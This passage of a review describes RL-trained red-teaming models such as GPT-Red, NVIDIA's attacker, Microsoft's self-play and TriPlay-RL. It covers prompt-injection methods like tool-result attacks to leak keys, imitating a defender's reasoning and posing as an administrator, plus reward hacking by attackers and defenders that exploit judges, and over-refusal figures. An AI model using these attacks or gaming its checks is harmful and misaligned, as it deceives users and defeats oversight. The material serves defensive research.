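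| Separate goals, five attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same with the style reward | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

For jailbreaks, each addition made the attacks more varied in style but somewhat less successful. The pattern is less clear for injections, where the differences in style diversity are no larger than the variation between runs. Beutel and colleagues list this variation as a limitation, along with the risk that the attacker model finds weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

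The jailbreak success rates depend on a general moderation classifier. When the researchers applied each goal's own criterion, success fell to 15 per cent for the one-attempt version and 3 per cent for the five-attempt versions. The reward for success in this task was the average of the classifier's score and the criterion's, so a flagged reply could earn half the reward without addressing the goal, and the attacker model mostly earned only that half. By Chen and colleagues' definition in *RL-JACK*, most of these successes aren't jailbreaks, because the reply doesn't answer the question. The injections didn't have this problem because the criterion was their only test.

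*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, applies the same idea to goals that the attacker model never saw in training. For each goal, a large language model writes five yes-or-no questions to test for success, along with specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise the request. The attacker model, Qwen3-8B, gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

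The best attacker on the validation set raised the success rate on the 15 training goals from 34 to 85 per cent. On unfamiliar goals, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist, its success rate was 29 per cent, compared with 21 per cent before training. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38 per cent. Most of the improvement was therefore on the goals used in training.

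The written questions seemed harder to exploit than a simple program. In an earlier experiment, the attacker model's only goal was to elicit malware, and the researchers rewarded it using a detector that only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for an unspecified script for security purposes, and the replies passed the check.

### One round of self-play

*Active Attacks* and DuoGuard both keep the target fixed while the attacker model improves. *Active Attacks* safety-tuned its target between rounds, and DuoGuard's developers retrained a classifier on the texts that fooled it. *Self-play* trains both the attacker and the target, usually called the defender, throughout, so each one's progress changes the other's task.

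Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI did this with an attacker model for prompt injections and jailbreaks. The defenders are agents, which means that they use tools such as web search, email and a command line to carry out tasks. A round for an indirect injection works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as finding a document in a company's files, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
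2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a single result that a tool returns to the defender, and a goal, such as making the defender send a simulated secret key to an outside address. The attacker model sees the goal, the user's latest message and the original content at that place.
3. The attacker model writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with token probabilities and comments from judges. It revises the draft and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits one final attack. The program discards the trials.
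4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker model earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender needs a reward for completing the task because it could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to read anything. This reward also means that both sides can fail at once, which happens when the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task.

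In most earlier methods, the attacker model could not make trial queries like those in step 3. It wrote a text and learned about the result only through training. Wallace and colleagues tested trial queries with an untrained attacker model. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it revised one attack after another than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write code that tests many variants at once. But it sometimes has access to the defender's token probabilities, which a real attacker would rarely get.

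The attacks became more elaborate during training. The early ones were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions or false claims of higher authority. Later, the attacker model learned to write text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, and the defender continued that text as if it had written it. The attacker's success rate against a given defender fell when the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and rose when the attacker found another.

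### Why the attacker model faces many defenders

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker model often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against another learning model therefore doesn't prevent mode collapse by itself. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by adding defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack.

Suppose attack A works 60 per cent of the time on defender X and 5 per cent on defender Y, and attack B does the reverse. If X is the only defender, always using A is the best policy. If the program alternates between X and Y, always using A succeeds only 32.5 per cent of the time. An attacker model that first tests which defender it is facing, and then picks A or B, succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With many defenders, the attacker model benefits from varying its attacks even without a novelty reward, but only because it can run tests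 before choosing an attack.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker model against nine defenders with fixed weights, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed, which suggests that the model had adapted them to particular defenders.

Training the defender too also made the attacker effective against a wider range of defenders. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including old ones. When only the attacker was trained, it became good mainly at breaking the defender it had trained against and was more likely to collapse.

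### Excluding attacks that break the rules

An attacker model that can edit whatever the defender reads could easily cheat, for example by rewriting the user's request or replacing a search tool's output with something the tool would never produce. The program therefore lets it change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and never files that the defender has good reason to trust, such as the user's standing instructions. Programs and language models then check the submitted text, including its length and whether it matches the tool's usual format. If the attack replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts that the defender needs to complete the task.

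Jailbreaks need different checks, because their reward comes from a judge that compares the reply with the most harmful answer possible. An attacker model could paste harmful text into its message and ask for a translation. The reply would score as harmful even though it told the user nothing new, so the program rejects such attacks. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

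Wallace and colleagues say they inspected these checks and found them highly effective, but they give no error rates. One group of published attacks shows that some cheating gets through. In one, the developer's rules forbid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker's message asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that enforces the rule counts Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attack succeeds. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly use such ambiguous cases. A person might well say that the defender did nothing wrong, in which case the attack succeeded because of an error in the judging program.

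### GPT-Red compared with people

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published run of reinforcement learning for safety.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people tried to plant indirect prompt injections. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not test its attacks. It did much better with trial queries, and GPT-Red did best. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from the opportunity to test and revise, which GPT-5.5 could also use without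 special training. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

A second test suggests that training matters most for difficult targets. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three attempts at ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They progressed about equally on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

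GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. Posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### How well GPT-5.6 held up

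To make its own models harder to attack, OpenAI added attacks from GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for each production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues measured the result in several ways.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it afresh in the competition's scenarios | Less than 4% of attacks succeed |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task left out of training | Resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
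| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | Resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's reasoning | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The results on held-out attacks are the most sobering, with almost half of the hardest set still working, but the way the attacks were chosen makes these results difficult to interpret. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against a particular defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Because attacks often fail on a defender they weren't written for, a different model might resist many of the chosen attacks without being more robust in general.

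The test in which GPT-Red writes new attacks avoids that problem. Still, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. An attacker model trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often. A low average success rate also offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts would more likely than not succeed. But the test left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model, so real attackers should find it harder to succeed than GPT-Red did.

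OpenAI trained the attacker, trained the defender and ran all of these tests. The paper announces no release of GPT-Red, and many of the test sets are internal, so outsiders can't repeat most of the measurements. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. The results for GPT-5.6 are therefore mainly evidence about injected text.

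### Keeping the attacker model strong enough

Self-play can also fail because one side wins too easily. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Microsoft, using models small enough for other researchers to train. Their attacker models have 7 or 14 billion parameters, and their defender has 7 billion. The attacker tries to jailbreak the defender, and both learn with GRPO.

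GRPO's baseline is again the average reward $\mu$ of a group, here several attacks on the same harmful question. The advantage of an attack with reward $r$ is its difference from that average, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If four attacks earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the successful attack gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the best score were 0.08 instead of 0.8, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. But if all four attacks earn 0, the attacker model learns nothing from them.

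When both models start without special training, the defender wins, because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker model alone first and then alternate, updating each model for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The attacker also earns a separate reward for the quality of its prompt, so it can still learn when every attack fails. They normalize each kind of reward within its group before adding them up, so that the reward that varies most doesn't dominate the total.

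They had to close loopholes on both sides. The attacker model sometimes answered the harmful question itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it, so a program sets the prompt reward to zero when the text is laid out like an answer. The defender could confuse the judge by switching languages, so a reply to an English question gets zero if more than 30 per cent of its letters are non-Latin.

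With up to five messages per conversation, the larger attacker model got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 for 91 per cent of the HarmBench questions. Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded on 60 per cent. Models that no longer refused harmful requests but had not been trained as attackers reached at most 55 per cent, so being willing to attack did not make them good at it.

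The table compares the resulting defenders with those from two earlier methods. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful prompts that succeed. The last gives the share of harmful-sounding but harmless requests that the defender doesn't refuse.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | Harmless requests accepted |
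|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the most robust defender, but that defender refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. The larger attacker model led to a more robust defender than the smaller one did. In a separate test, the success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent when the attacker started untrained. But that test had only three runs per version, and the results with the untrained attacker varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that the difference could be due to chance.

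### When a learning defender keeps attacks varied

The Microsoft attacker models settled on a few ways of framing the request, even though the defender kept learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two known remedies that keep the choice of tokens more random. One was hard to tune and increased variety only slightly, while the other preserved the randomness but didn't change the dominant strategy. The researchers suspect that the narrow attacks explain why their defender remained weak against role-play jailbreaks, and they suggest rewarding attackers for new strategies or training them against many defenders.

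The novelty reward that the NVIDIA researchers tried helped in some runs, but training collapsed when they added it to their best settings. The reward compares each attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, not with the attacker's own recent attacks. An attacker model could therefore collect the full novelty reward each time by repeating one unusual attack.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of a novelty term and a learning defender separately in *TriPlay-RL*. Their attacker model rewrites a harmful request to get it past several defenders at once. In the full method, the main defender and the judge also keep learning, and the novelty term penalizes the attacker for resembling its earlier successes in wording or embedding. The table shows the results of removing the penalty, the other models' training or both. Variety runs from 0 to 1, and the last two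 columns give success rates against two outside models.

| Other models keep learning | Novelty penalty | Variety | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Here, training against opponents that also learned preserved far more variety in the attacks than the penalty did. The collapsed attacker, which used only one kind of attack, did best against the weaker target, Nemotron, because that attack was enough to exploit Nemotron's obvious weakness. It almost never succeeded against Llama.

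In the last row, the attacker model collapsed completely even though it faced several defenders, which seems to contradict OpenAI's experience. The reward may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues send each prompt to all the defenders and add up the results, so the best prompt works on as many of them as possible. GPT-Red faces one defender at a time and can test it first, so it benefits from having a different attack for each. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two projects also differ in their models, tasks and amount of training.

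### Training the judge as a third player

Tan and colleagues also train the judge, because they argue that a fixed one can't give reliable rewards as attacks and replies change. The judge sorts the defender's replies into three classes. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a plain refusal earns 0, and a safe reply that also helps the user earns 1, so the defender gains nothing by refusing everything. Several other models vote on the correct class of each reply used to train the judge, so the researchers need very few human labels.

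After ten rounds, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent. The defender's scores on reasoning and programming tests hardly changed.

The judges' accuracy also rose, from 48.2 to 56.2 per cent for the version with 4 billion parameters, from 54.9 to 64.3 per cent for the one with 8 billion, and from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent for the one with 14 billion. The two smaller judges still misclassified more than a third of the test replies, so they must often have rewarded the wrong behavior. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers kept only replies for which two labeling methods agreed.

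Training the judge can correct some of the errors that attacker models exploit. If the attacker finds replies that the judge wrongly labels unsafe, those replies enter the judge's training data, and the vote can supply the right label. But if the voting models make the same mistake, training reinforces the judge's error, the attacker gets more reward for exploiting it, and the next round contains more examples of it. Tan and colleagues warn that errors may grow this way and recommend outside checks where the stakes are high.

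### Toxic replies to harmless messages

None of these projects sets out to find polite questions that draw an insult, which Perez and colleagues looked for in 2022. GPT-Red looks for injections and jailbreaks, and the attacker models from Microsoft and TriPlay-RL start from lists of harmful requests. The NVIDIA researchers include insults, profanity and toxicity among their training goals. But they instruct the attacker model to write as a malicious user who disguises the request, so an insult counts as a success even if the message asked for one.

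Researchers still measure toxic text, but in the 2026 work described earlier, ToxiPrompt elicited it with obscene prompts, and Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu used non-toxic openings without a trained attacker. The newer work on self-play uses harmless messages mainly to check that the defender stays useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues' final tests on such messages count how often the defender doesn't refuse, so an insulting reply to a polite question could count as a success.
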